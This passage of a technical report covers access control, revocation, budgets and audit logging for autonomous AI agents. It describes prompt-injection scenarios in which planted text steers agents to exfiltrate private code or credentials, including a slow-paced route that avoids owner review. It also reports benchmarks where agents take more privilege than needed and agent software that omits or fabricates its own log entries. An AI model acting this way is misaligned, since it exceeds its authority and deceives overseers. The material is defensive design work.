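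Giving the agent a token is simpler than using a gateway, and adequate for a low-risk job. The agent can call the database directly, and the team has one less service to run. A leak does little harm if the token covers a single read-only operation, lasts a minute and works only with the runtime's key. A gateway becomes more worthwhile as credentials get broader or last longer.

A gateway can hide a password from an agent, but this doesn't stop the agent from misusing it, because the gateway adds the password to any request that passes its checks. If the gateway checks only the agent's identity, an agent that follows planted instructions can do everything the password allows.

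The gateway therefore needs to identify the task. Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to put the check. A check close to the model has access to the task but is easier to bypass, while one close to the database is hard to bypass but often receives only the identity of the calling account. A gateway sits between the two and receives the requested operation and its target. If each request carries a task number, the gateway can look up the task's scope with the broker instead of relying on the agent's description.

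The database must also refuse network connections from anywhere except the gateway, or the agent could bypass the gateway with another credential. A gateway usually ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens its own to the database, so the database receives the gateway's identity instead of the agent's. Kasselman and colleagues recommend putting the agent's identity in the message itself when a proxy interrupts the connection this way. Without that, or a separate account for each job, the database's own log will record every agent's work under the gateway's identity.

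Some services accept only a static API key, a fixed string with no built-in expiry. Kasselman and colleagues call such keys an "antipattern" for agents because a key works for anyone who has it, doesn't identify the caller, usually lasts a long time and is hard to replace. When a company can't avoid using one, a gateway is the best place to keep it. The broker gives the agent a short-lived grant to use the gateway, which adds the key to the agent's requests. When the task ends, the agent loses access even though the key still works.

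A gateway that holds the service's key can make the agent's access temporary, but the key itself remains a standing privilege. A thief who gets the key from the gateway can bypass the task limits by calling the service directly. A team can reduce that risk by replacing the key regularly and, where the service allows it, restricting the key to the gateway's network address. Giving each agent its own key also lets the team revoke one without stopping the other agents.

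### When the smallest available permission is too large

A broker can only grant permissions that the target system offers. Suppose the orders database runs on PostgreSQL, where creating an index has long required ownership of the table. An owner can also read, add, change and delete rows, and can empty, restructure or drop the table. An account that can create the index can therefore also do at least seven things that the task doesn't need.

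A temporary account for creating an index would still need the table owner's rights, so it could drop the table in the few minutes before it expired. A detailed token doesn't prevent this on its own either, because PostgreSQL enforces its own permissions and doesn't check for an action called "create_index" in a token.

The gateway has to limit the agent to creating an index on the orders table. It could hold the owner's credential, inspect each statement the agent writes and reject anything else. This is risky because a database language has many ways to express an operation, and a filter may parse a statement differently from the database. An index definition can also call a function, so even a permitted statement may run other code.

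It is safer for the gateway to accept only a table name and a list of columns from the agent, rather than a whole statement. The gateway can check both against the database's catalogue, then write the statement from a fixed template. The agent still decides which columns to index, which is the part that needs judgement. The template can also include the option that lets customers keep placing orders while the database builds the index, so the agent can't leave it out.

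Someone has to write and test a template for every kind of change, which limits this method to recurring jobs. For an unusual repair, the choice may be between giving an agent the owner's full rights and waiting for a person. The owner's rights over a production table are too broad for an agent that reads text from outside the company, so the repair should wait unless the outage is very costly.

### Unused time and the end of the task

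A lease grants permission for a fixed period, then expires automatically. It is the simplest protection against access that nobody remembers to revoke, but its length rarely matches the time the task takes. Suppose the shortest token a service issues lasts 15 minutes and the agent finishes the index job in three. The token stays valid for another 12 minutes. At ten requests a second, the agent or someone who stole the token could send 7,200 requests in that time.

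The gateway can shorten this period even when the issuing service can't. If only the gateway holds the token, it can discard it after three minutes and refuse further requests for that task. The token is still valid, but nobody else has a copy. The gateway can also count uses. The index job needs one successful change, so the gateway can withdraw the right to create an index after the first success and leave the agent a few more minutes of read access to confirm that queries are faster.

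A task can also outlast its token. Building the index on a large table might take 40 minutes. A database that checks credentials only at login would normally let the running statement finish, but the agent couldn't reconnect with the expired token to check the result. Surapani and colleagues warn that expiry mid-task can force a new authorisation that lacks the original purpose.

When an access token expires, an OAuth program usually gets a new one by using a refresh token. Jones and colleagues say that a token exchange will typically not produce a refresh token, though it can when the user is absent and work must continue. Unattended agents seem to fit that exception, but an agent with a refresh token can keep extending its access long after the job is over. The broker should renew the lease itself, and only while the task record is open and the database shows that the build is still running.

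A person or system then has to declare the task finished. The agent is often the first to detect this and should be able to give up access early. It shouldn't be able to keep access by staying silent, because a steered agent may never report that it is done. In the index job, the database can confirm that the index exists, and the monitoring service can confirm that queries have recovered. The broker should end the right to make changes when either confirmation arrives, the runtime shuts down, a person cancels the job or the lease runs out, whichever happens first.

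It is harder to tell when a loosely defined task has ended. An investigation into why customers are complaining about slow pages, for example, has no database entry that marks its end. The company can issue the credential on a short lease and renew it in stages, or split the investigation into smaller jobs that each have a visible result.

### How long revocation takes

Revocation ends a grant before it is due to expire. Surapani and colleagues list reasons to revoke that have no close equivalent for human staff, such as a change to the agent's model or prompt, text planted in its memory, or a detected prompt injection. They also recommend a suspended state between active and retired, so that a team can stop an agent without deleting the identity that ties it to past actions.

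Kasselman and colleagues present short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. This works well when a task ends routinely, because the few minutes left on the credential usually pass without incident, but it works poorly in an emergency. If the broker detects an attack four minutes into a token's 15-minute lifetime and can only wait for the token to expire, the attacker has 11 minutes left.

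The delay depends on how the target service checks tokens. Some tokens contain everything the service needs, including the issuer's signature and the end time, so it can accept them without contacting the broker. This is fast and works even when the broker is down, but the service will accept a revoked token until it expires. Alternatively, the service can check with the broker that the token is still valid, and may cache the result for a while to save time. The table shows the effect in the example, assuming ten requests a second.

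| How the request is checked | Longest use after revocation | Further requests |
|---|---|---|
| The database interface checks only the signature and end time | 11 minutes | 6,600 |
| The database interface asks the broker and remembers the answer for one minute | 1 minute | 600 |
| A gateway asks the broker about every request | None, apart from requests already on their way | 0 |

Checking every request with the broker delays each one, and if the broker fails, all the agents stop. A company could accept cached answers for requests to read statistics and require a fresh answer for requests to make changes, which are rarer and matter more.

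Revoking a credential may not end a connection that is already open. Many databases check a password only at login, so deleting the password leaves the current session running. The broker also has to close the session and cancel any statement in progress. Whatever the agent has already changed or copied remains, and needs separate handling.

Token exchange adds another delay to revocation. Jones and colleagues state that an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, and that revoking the old one doesn't generally revoke the new one. If a broker cancels only the token it first issued, tokens obtained from it through exchange may still work elsewhere. The broker therefore needs its own record of every token that came from each grant.

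### Products for agents

Several vendors now sell parts of this process. In July 2026, the password-management company 1Password launched a PAM product using technology from Apono, which had joined it in June. 1Password says the product creates accounts or privileges on request, limits them to the task and removes them automatically (Help Net Security, *1Password targets standing privileges with new access management capabilities*). It sets the permissions inside the target system, such as a database or cloud platform. It can approve low-risk requests under company policy, and it sends riskier ones to a reviewer through tools such as Slack.

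These are the company's claims, and the report includes no independent test of them. The report describes access as ending "when the work is done", but in the list of features it ends with each session. A session can close before the work is finished or stay open long afterwards, so a buyer should ask which event ends access.

1Password also released a public preview of a credential broker for GitHub Actions, the service that runs the workflows discussed earlier. The company says the broker verifies the identity of each workflow run, issues credentials for that run alone and logs every delivery. A workflow run is easier to manage than most agent tasks because GitHub starts it, names it and detects when it ends. The preview therefore doesn't show that the same approach works for an agent whose task has no clear boundary.

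1Password reports that 40% of developers give agents persistent access to systems or credentials. Like the estimates of unused permissions, this figure comes from a company that sells a remedy for the problem, and Help Net Security doesn't describe the survey behind it.

Okta's demonstration of a one-session certificate is similar, but it began with a person logging in. The large cloud platforms also offer related controls. Surapani and colleagues report that Amazon's can restrict which groups of actions an agent may use, Google's can assign separate credentials to separate tools, and Microsoft's can give a running program an identity and a role. In their assessment, none of these credentials records which task justifies a call. A company that wants task limits today would probably have to combine one of these products with its own task records and gateway rules.

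### Passing less authority to sub-agents

An agent may divide its work among other agents. The agent that receives the slow-query alert could ask one sub-agent to study the table's statistics and another to create the index. The sub-agent that studies the statistics does not need to change anything, so it should receive only read access to the orders table. If both sub-agents share the lead agent's credential, text planted in a slow query could steer the sub-agent that reads it into using that credential to make changes.

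*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes how small misunderstandings can spread along a chain of agents when each one passes on any instruction that breaks no firm rule. Surapani and colleagues point to a related loss of information. The lead agent summarises the task for its helper, and the helper then calls a tool with a credential that identifies a program but not the original job, so the tool cannot tell that the request has drifted from what the company wanted.

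One remedy is a token that its holder can narrow but never widen. Surapani and colleagues discuss macaroons, an existing design in which a holder can add conditions to a token, such as a limit to one table, a maximum number of uses or an earlier end time. The lead agent could add "read only" without contacting the broker, then pass the token to the sub-agent, which couldn't remove the condition. However, the receiving service has to be able to interpret every condition, and newer versions designed for agents are early proposals.

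With token exchange, the broker has to narrow each agent's permissions. A token can list all the agents in the chain, but Jones and colleagues require services to base access decisions only on the current agent and the token's main contents. The list is useful for an audit but doesn't limit what an agent can do. If a sub-agent should have only read access, the broker must write that limit into the new token's own permissions.

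The broker then needs to confirm that the new permissions are narrower. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that no standard method can compare any two structured requests, because each service defines its own terms. For example, "write" may include the right to read in one service but not in another. A broker for the orders database therefore needs comparison rules written for that database. If the broker can't establish from those rules that a request is narrower, it should treat it as a request for more authority.

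When a sub-agent exchanges the lead agent's token for a new one, the broker should make the new token expire no later than the original. Otherwise, if the lead agent's token ends at 3:15 and a sub-agent exchanges it at 3:14 for one that lasts 15 minutes, the sub-agent keeps its access until 3:29, 14 minutes after the lead agent lost its own, and a further exchange could extend it again. If the issuing service has a 15-minute minimum, it can't issue a one-minute token, so the broker should keep the token in the gateway and have the gateway refuse the sub-agent's requests after 3:15.

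Kurtz and Krawiecka say that delegation between agents through A2A, Google's 2025 protocol for agents from different systems, still lacks accountability that anyone can verify cryptographically. Until that changes, an agent outside the company's own platform should probably receive data for its part of the work but no credential. For the index job, the lead agent could send such a helper the table's statistics, get back a suggested list of columns and then submit the change through the gateway.

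## Granting more privilege during a task when no person is waiting

A scope prepared in advance can turn out to be too small once the agent has looked at the system. Suppose the agent lists the indexes on the orders table and finds that the one it needs exists but is unusable, because a build failed halfway last week. The agent has to drop that index before building a working one, but its scope doesn't allow it to drop anything.

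Whoever prepared the scope could have foreseen this, but no one can anticipate every problem. For example, the disk may be too full for another index, or a long-running report may hold a lock that blocks the index build.

When nobody is on shift, the broker can refuse the extra permission, queue the request until morning, or grant it within limits that the agent's owner set earlier. Refusing or queueing the request protects the data but leaves the shop slow overnight. A queued request may also be out of date by morning, for example if an administrator has already dropped the index by hand, so the broker should check the facts again before it acts on an approval.

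The owner can set a narrow limit in advance. For example, an agent fixing slow queries might be allowed to drop an index only if the database marks it as unusable. This condition doesn't depend on the agent's claims, and dropping an unusable index loses no data. But such a rule covers only situations that someone anticipated. For others, an organisation has to rely on a person's approval, the agent's own restraint, or a general limit on how much extra privilege the agent can take.

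### How well people review approval requests

Much of the evidence on approval comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. By default, it originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this default prevents users from starting a large task and walking away. Users also accepted nearly every prompt, 93% according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

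Most commands are harmless and even a careful reviewer would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is more informative. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. They worked in a test environment, so they probably took less care than an administrator would with a live database.

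People do review some requests more carefully. In the same article, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Some of those rejections must be about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but the gap is still some reason to ask a person about a few large decisions instead of many small ones.

Anthropic handed the approvals to a second model, a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier calls, where an attacker may have planted text. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment.

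The classifier did less well on real cases. In Anthropic's tests, it let through 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. Anthropic sells the product and ran these tests itself, but it warns that the classifier doesn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. The orders database is that kind of infrastructure, so a classifier could reasonably veto an extra permission there, but it shouldn't be the only check before an agent gets the right to drop a table.

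Claude Code hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the process ends if no user is present. This is sensible for any unattended agent, since repeated refusals usually mean that the agent has misunderstood the job or that someone is steering it.

### What agents choose when several tools would do

An agent with good judgement would need less supervision. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests that judgement with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with six tools, three ordinary and three with more privilege than the task needs, and any one of them can complete it. To change an employee's manager, for instance, the agent can file a standard personnel form or write directly to the employee database.

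The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The test counts a run as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool while it still has an ordinary one to try. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

Agents made worse choices after ordinary tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after one ordinary tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35. A lost connection is not evidence that the task needs more privilege, so a broker should ignore an agent's report that a narrower tool failed unless the target system confirms that a missing permission caused the failure.

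Ordinary safety training didn't stop agents from choosing more privilege than they needed. Yang and colleagues trained agents to refuse harmful requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the harmfulness score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege itself worked better, reducing over-privileged choices to 27.0% on Qwen3-8B.

The exact rates depend on the set-up. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same tasks on eight models and measured 12.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 55.9% in the original test. They also noticed that the scoring doesn't count cases where an agent tries each ordinary tool once and then picks a powerful one, even though a second call to any of the ordinary tools would have worked.

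The main experiment added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". On Qwen3.5-397B, the labels cut over-privileged choices from 38.4% to 19.1%, but most of this improvement was only a delay, because the model tried the ordinary tools first and then used a powerful one anyway. Labels combined with an instruction to prefer low privilege and retry did more, raising the share of tasks the model completed with ordinary tools alone from 18.8% to 51.1%.

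An agent that avoids powerful tools can also leave tasks unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never used a powerful tool too early, but without the labels or the instruction it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. A person at the keyboard could have told it to try again, but if nobody is there at three in the morning, the orders table stays slow because of an error that would have cleared by itself.

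Both tests use simulated tools and short tasks, and real tools rarely all fail on the first call. The tests still show that information and instructions improve an agent's choices but don't make them dependable, so the limit has to be enforced outside the model.

### Charging for extra privilege

One way to set a general limit is to give each agent a budget and deduct from it when the agent is granted privilege. The idea was first meant for people. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed how intelligence agencies share secrets. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (2004), JASON argued that an agency should let risk rise to the highest level it can tolerate instead of minimising it. JASON wanted to judge the risk of each transaction. The Washington Times (2004) quotes the example that reading a document once on a secure screen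 is less risky than taking away a paper copy. Riskier access would use more tokens. According to Parkinson and colleagues, one token stood for a day's on-screen access to one document by an average person with Secret clearance.

*Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which employees pay for each task from a budget that expires at the end of a period. They can also buy tasks outside their role at a higher price. In one example, a hospital intern has 200 units for a week, and a task that costs 7 units for someone in the right role costs the intern 35. The intern can deal with an unexpected need without waiting for an administrator, but the budget limits how often.

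*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, in which Parkinson and colleagues adapt these schemes to agents, sets three limits:

- The baseline is the small set of permissions that the agent holds at rest, free of charge.
- The envelope is the most the agent may hold without a change of policy. Its owner sets it, and it does the same work as the role ceiling described earlier.
- The ceiling is a list of operations and combinations that the organisation's security team forbids at any price.

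The most important combination the ceiling forbids comes from Meta's Agents Rule of Two. Under that rule, a session may involve any two of untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that sends data out or changes something, but never all three. These conditions resemble the "lethal trifecta" described earlier, but the third also covers channels that change something.

Noyan's similar rules, which were based on the permissions an agent held before it started, blocked many ordinary tasks. Here the broker checks what the session has held so far. If the agent reads a private file and then gives up access, the text is still in the model's context, so the session still counts as holding sensitive data. That status ends only when the agent's context is gone, and the agent can't start a new session for itself.

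Between the baseline and the envelope, the agent pays for each extra permission by the minute:

cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each w is the weight of one permission. Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering.

The multiplier s, which applies to the base price, rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. It equals 1 / (1 − p), where p is the share of the combination that the session already has. Under the Rule of Two, s is 1.5 for a session with one of the three properties and 3 for a session with two. Adding the third would make the price infinite, but the broker refuses any such request before calculating a price.

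Each h increases the penalty for repeated requests. It starts at 1 and rises with every recent request, including refused ones. In the paper's example, each request adds 0.25, and that addition halves every 30 minutes.

The broker grants each permission on a lease of at most L/w, so more powerful permissions end sooner. With L at 60 minutes, the scheme gives these figures:

| Permission | Weight | Longest lease | Cost per minute, one risky property | Cost per minute, two risky properties |
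|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 1 | 60 minutes | 1.5 | 3 |
| Write | 3 | 20 minutes | 4.5 | 9 |
| Administer | 9 | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 13.5 | 27 |

Holding permissions draws on a budget that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. Before granting a request, the broker checks that the budget could cover all the permissions the agent would then hold for a set time (10 minutes in the example). If it couldn't, the request goes to the owner, who can approve it and add a top-up for that request only. When the budget reaches zero, the broker withdraws every permission above the baseline.

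The agent sees the price of each option before it chooses and can return a permission early to stop the charge. It is uncertain whether agents will use this information well. The experiment with labelled tools tested part of the idea, but its labels were fixed and the agents had no budget.

### What the budget guarantees

The budget puts a limit on how much extra authority an agent can hold over time. Authority here means the weight of each extra permission multiplied by the minutes the agent holds it. Over any period:

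authority held ≤ budget at the start + refill during the period + top-ups

An agent that starts with a full budget of 600 units, refilled at 5 units a minute, can use at most 900 units of authority in an hour without top-ups. That is enough to hold five write permissions for the whole hour. The multipliers can only reduce how much authority the agent can hold, because they only increase the units each permission uses.

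The limit holds whatever the model does, including when an attacker controls it completely, but it rests on four assumptions:

1. Every route by which the agent can act passes through the broker.
2. The baseline itself contains no forbidden combination.
3. Someone has labelled untrusted input, sensitive data and outward channels correctly.
4. Credentials expire with their leases, and the broker can revoke them within a known delay.

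Parkinson and colleagues consider the first assumption the most demanding. A single tool server with its own administrator password, a problem described earlier, is enough to violate it. The fourth is only approximately true of real systems, so the limit has to account for any privileges the agent holds during the revocation delay.

Much of the scheme is unnecessary for this guarantee. Any metered budget gives the same limit, which Parkinson and colleagues credit to the budget-aware roles of Salim and colleagues. The multipliers and visible prices are meant to influence what an agent buys. A team that wanted only the guarantee could use fixed prices and a list of forbidden combinations.

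### A build fix and an attack

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a coding agent on GitHub. Its user has 48 private repositories, maintains a public one, A, and contributes to another public one, D. The agent's baseline lets it read the issues on A and D, which strangers can write, so every session starts with untrusted input. The envelope covers reading and writing all 50 repositories. The budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. There is no prototype, and the figures below come from a short simulation whose settings the researchers chose to make the mechanism visible.

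At minute 40, the agent is assigned to fix a failed build in A. It first takes read access, at 1.5 units a minute, to find the fault. At minute 46 it adds write access, and the rate rises to about 14 units a minute because the session now combines untrusted input with a channel that changes something public. At minute 52 it finishes and returns both permissions. The task uses 93 units in total, 9 before the agent adds write access and 84 after.

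Taking both permissions at the start and keeping them for a full 20-minute lease would have totalled 240 units. Returning them at minute 52 would have reduced the total to 144. Early return therefore accounts for almost two thirds of the saving. A broker can get much of that benefit without the agent's cooperation by ending the grant when the build passes.

The attack begins at minute 90, when the agent summarises the issues on D, one of which contains an instruction to collect and publish the user's private code. From minute 92 the agent requests another private repository every minute, and the cost rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute as the number of private repositories reaches eight. At minute 96 the agent tries to publish through a pull request on D. The broker refuses because the session already has untrusted input and sensitive data, so the ceiling rules out an outward channel.

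At minute 100 the budget can't cover a ninth repository, so the request goes to the owner. The next 21 requests join it, so the owner receives one request for 22 private repositories from an agent that is supposed to be summarising issues. Just after minute 110 the budget runs out and the agent loses all eight repositories. A second attempt to publish fails at minute 125 because the session still counts as holding private data. The owner never replies, and the request lapses at minute 130.

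The ceiling prevented the leak. The budget limited the agent to eight repositories, for 11 to 18 minutes each, which is ample time to copy them. A more careful attacker could have the agent take one repository a minute, copy it in ten seconds and return it. With the same settings, even the 48th would use only about 4 units, less than the budget regains in a minute, so the agent could read all 48 private repositories without any request reaching the owner.

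Parkinson and colleagues accept the general point and state that the limit applies to exposure rather than harm. They recommend putting any irreversible action under the ceiling or requiring approval for each use. For the orders database, the agent should never be able to use its budget to gain the right to drop a table. A budget is better suited to actions that do more damage the longer they continue, and to revealing unusual bursts of requests.

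### Emergencies, time-outs and drained budgets

Any system that refuses requests needs a way to override refusals in emergencies, but experience in hospitals shows how easily overrides become routine. Salim and colleagues cite research at eight Norwegian hospitals where about 74% of staff could override a refusal to open a patient's record. Overrides accounted for 17% of all record accesses. Of the active records that staff opened in one month, 54% had been opened through an override. The number of overrides made it impractical to check them for misuse.

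Those were professionals who had to answer for what they did. An unattended agent shouldn't be able to declare an emergency, because planted text could make it do so. The monitoring service can do it instead, for example when customers' payments start to fail. The extra permissions should still be the least harmful ones that would help. Salim and colleagues make the same point with the example of an intern who needs a patient's file in an emergency, and who should be allowed to read it on screen but not print it. For the orders database, an emergency rule might let the agent cancel a report that is blocking other queries, since someone can run the report again in the morning. The rule should also page a person immediately, even if the agent doesn't have to wait for an answer.

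Requests to an owner need a time-out, and no reply by the deadline has to count as refusal. The 30 minutes in the GitHub example might suit an owner at a desk. At night the request would expire before most people read it, so the company should either send it to whoever is on call or accept that it will fail. The agent then needs a fallback that doesn't require the permission. In the index job, it can leave the broken index alone, record what it found and close the task, so that the administrator has a diagnosis in the morning.

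An attacker can also use up the budget to stop legitimate work. Parkinson and colleagues call this an attack on availability, not a safety failure, and note that an empty budget is a warning sign. After the simulated attack, the budget refills from zero at 5 units a minute. Read and write access to A uses at least 12 units a minute, and the broker requires enough for 10 minutes, so another build fix that needs both would wait at least 24 minutes. The recent burst of requests would increase the units needed and lengthen the wait. Sub-agents share the budget of the agent that started them, so one steered sub-agent can halt the whole job. Separate budgets for unrelated jobs would limit the damage, as long as an agent can't gain a new budget by starting another job.

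The ceiling also blocks some legitimate work. An agent that has read private code and untrusted input can't publish anything in that session, even if its task is to move the private code to a public repository. The same rule could block the index job. The alert quotes text that a customer typed, and creating an index changes the database. If the security team also labels the table's statistics as sensitive, which is reasonable because they can include samples of real values, the session has all three properties and the broker denies the request to create the index.

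Starting a second session doesn't help if it has the same three properties. Parkinson and colleagues suggest either an exception that the owner approves each time it is used, or a trusted step that passes cleaned input to a separate session. The gateway template described earlier could serve as that step. One session would study the slow query and choose the columns to index. The gateway would check them, and then a separate session that had never read the customer's text would request the index.

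The size of the budget largely determines how much legitimate work the scheme refuses, but there is little guidance on how to set it. *Optimal budget allocation in budget-based access control* notes that earlier research focused more on how to build budgets into access control than on how large they should be. Parkinson and colleagues propose replaying records of past tasks, both honest and hostile, to find settings under which ordinary jobs are rarely referred to the owner and attacks exhaust their budget early.

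They also want the broker to track which extra permissions recur. If an agent needs the same one in a set share of its recent tasks, the broker proposes adding it to the baseline, and the owner decides. Frequent use shows that the work needs the permission, but not that the agent can safely hold it all the time. If agents on slow-query jobs keep requesting permission to drop broken indexes, the owner could add a narrow rule to the prepared scope, but should first find out why so many index builds are failing.

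## Recording an agent's session as structured requests

A company needs a record of an agent's work to find out why so many index builds fail, or what the agent did with an extra permission. For a human administrator, a screen recording of the session captures even things that nobody thought to log, such as a warning she ignored or a customer's file open in another window.

An agent that works only through APIs has no screen to record, and it can send requests too fast for a person to follow. Its session can instead be captured as request records, structured log entries that each tie one API call to the agent, the task, the credential and the policy decision. A program can search and compare these records more easily than video, but they contain only the fields somebody chose in advance. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that shows an agent calling a database but omits the query's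 arguments and the data that came back, so an auditor can't reconstruct the call. The paper therefore scores a log separately on the share of relevant actions it contains and on whether each entry has enough fields to reconstruct the action.

### One request, field by field

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight fields for each action an agent takes. The example below arranges the request to create the index under those fields and adds a few lines identifying the task and the credential. Its names and values are invented.

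```json
{
  "record": 7,
  "time": "2026-10-05T03:02:41.118Z",
  "task": "t-7731",
  "agent": "db-repair/instance-3",
  "credential": "g-2094",
  "call": "c-07",
  "proposed": {
    "tool": "create_index",
    "database": "production-db",
    "table": "orders",
    "columns": ["customer_id", "created_at"]
  },
  "policy": {"scope": "slow-query", "version": 12, "verdict": "allow"},
  "approval": null,
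  "executed": "CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY ix_t7731 ON orders (customer_id, created_at)",
  "effects": {"status": "succeeded", "finished": "2026-10-05T03:04:09.502Z"},
  "context": [
    {"source": "alert", "trusted": false, "sha256": "9c1e..."},
    {"source": "index_list", "trusted": true, "sha256": "47ab..."}
  ],
  "code": {"runtime": "sha256:5be1...", "model": "model-and-version"},
  "delegation": {"from": "monitoring-service", "parent": null},
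  "previous": "sha256:e20f..."
}
```

**Record, time, task, agent and credential.** The record number makes gaps visible, and a common time zone lets reviewers line up logs from different systems. The task number comes from the broker, and the agent's name comes from its workload identity. The credential field holds the grant number, never the token, because anyone who can read the log could otherwise use the token. With these fields, a reviewer can see which task a call was made for, which the credential alone doesn't show.

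**Call** identifies the tool call the model made. OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how programs report their activity, represents a tool call with an identifier, a name and its arguments. Using the same field names lets existing monitoring tools read the log. However, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* still has "Development" status, and the project has moved its generative AI definitions to a separate repository, so some names are likely to change.

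The "proposed" field holds the tool and arguments the model chose. Bindschaedler and colleagues call this field "intent", but it records only the proposed call, not the purpose of the task. The "executed" field holds the statement the gateway generated from its template. If the agent indexes the wrong column, comparing these two fields shows whether the model chose the wrong column or the template introduced the error. The "effects" field holds the database's reply, not the agent's description of it.

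An audit log can easily leave out the arguments of a request. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the IETF's current draft on agent identity sets seven minimum audit fields, which include the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient of an email. A log with only those fields would show that an agent created an index, but not on which table.

The **policy** field records the prepared scope, its version and the verdict. The version is needed because the team may later change the scope, and an auditor has to judge the request by the version in force when it was made. Refused requests need records too, because a burst of them is a warning sign.

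The **approval** field is empty here because a prepared scope allowed the request. If a person had approved it, the field would record who they were, when they approved it and the prompt they saw. The broker has to supply this entry. Zhao gives a hypothetical example in which an agent emails a document to a press address after a user confirms the email in the agent's chat window. The agent's log contains the confirmation, but the server that grants permissions has no approved grant for that recipient and attachment. The company's policy required more than the confirmation, which shows only that someone clicked a button from a user's account.

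The **context** field lists the texts the model had received, each with a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes labelling each text with its source, how far to trust it and how confidential it is. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a coding agent reads an issue containing hidden instructions, then copies the developer's cloud credentials to an outside server and deletes the project's history. The agent's log contains only legitimate-looking tool calls. With a context field, a reviewer could see that the agent read a stranger's text just before it opened the credentials file. That wouldn't prove the text caused the theft, but the reviewer would know to examine it.

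The "code" field identifies the exact software and model. The "delegation" field records who passed on the task and, if that was another agent, points to the matching record in that agent's log. The last field, "previous", helps reveal tampering.

The gateway should save the record in two steps. It should store everything up to "executed" before it sends the statement, then add the effects in a linked entry afterwards. If it saved nothing until the database replied and then crashed, the company would have a new index but no record of the request that created it.

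Official requirements for log content are less demanding than this example. FedRAMP is the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. Its *Audit and Accountability (AU)* reproduces the logging controls in NIST SP 800-53, the government's main catalogue of security controls. These controls require each record to establish what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and who or what was involved. A company can meet all six requirements without recording the task or the policy version. To include those, it has to add them itself under an enhancement that lets organisations define extra fields.

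### Where to record

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes recorders built into the agent's runtime from those that intercept requests at a boundary, such as a gateway or a tool. In the index job, the database's audit log is another source of records.

| Recorder | What it can record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's runtime | The texts the model read, the calls it proposed, and steps that never led to a request | Anything that faulty or compromised software leaves out |
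| Gateway | The task, the request, the policy decision and the reply | Any request that takes another route |
| Database audit log | Every statement the database runs, if the team configures it that way, and the account that sent it | The task, the policy decision and any request the gateway refused |

The runtime has the most detail, but it is also the software under review. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues on logs that an agent's software kept about itself. The researchers left out some events and made up others, 28 changes in all. A check for edits to the log flagged none of them, because nobody had edited the log after the software wrote it. A log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

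The gateway is the best place for the main record, because it runs separately from the agent and has both the task and the exact request. But it doesn't record requests that bypass it.

The database log covers that gap, since a statement has to reach the database to have any effect. On its own, though, the log records only that an account created an index at 3:02.

A task number joins the three logs. The runtime and the gateway can store it as a field. For the database, the broker can put it in the name of the temporary account, or the gateway can add it to each statement as a comment. The gateway has to write the comment itself, because an agent that wrote its own could give the number of another task. The joined records for the index job might look like this:

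| Time | Gateway | Database, account task_7731 |
|---|---|---|
| 3:01:12 | Read statistics for orders: allowed | Read of the statistics |
| 3:01:15 | List indexes on orders: allowed | Read of the index catalogue |
| 3:01:50 | Read customers table: refused | No entry |
| 3:02:41 | Create index on orders: allowed | Index creation |
| 3:03:05 | No entry | Read of the customers table |

This table can replace the film for most purposes. A reviewer can follow the job from start to finish and would notice the last row at once. That row means either that someone used the account without going through the gateway or that the gateway failed to log a request. Neither log alone would reveal this. The refused request at 3:01:50 makes the first explanation more likely.

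The comparison between the gateway and database logs has to run in both directions. An entry found only in the database log suggests that a statement bypassed the gateway or that the gateway's record was lost. An allowed request found only in the gateway log suggests that the statement never reached the database or that the database log is incomplete.

### Deciding what a log can prove

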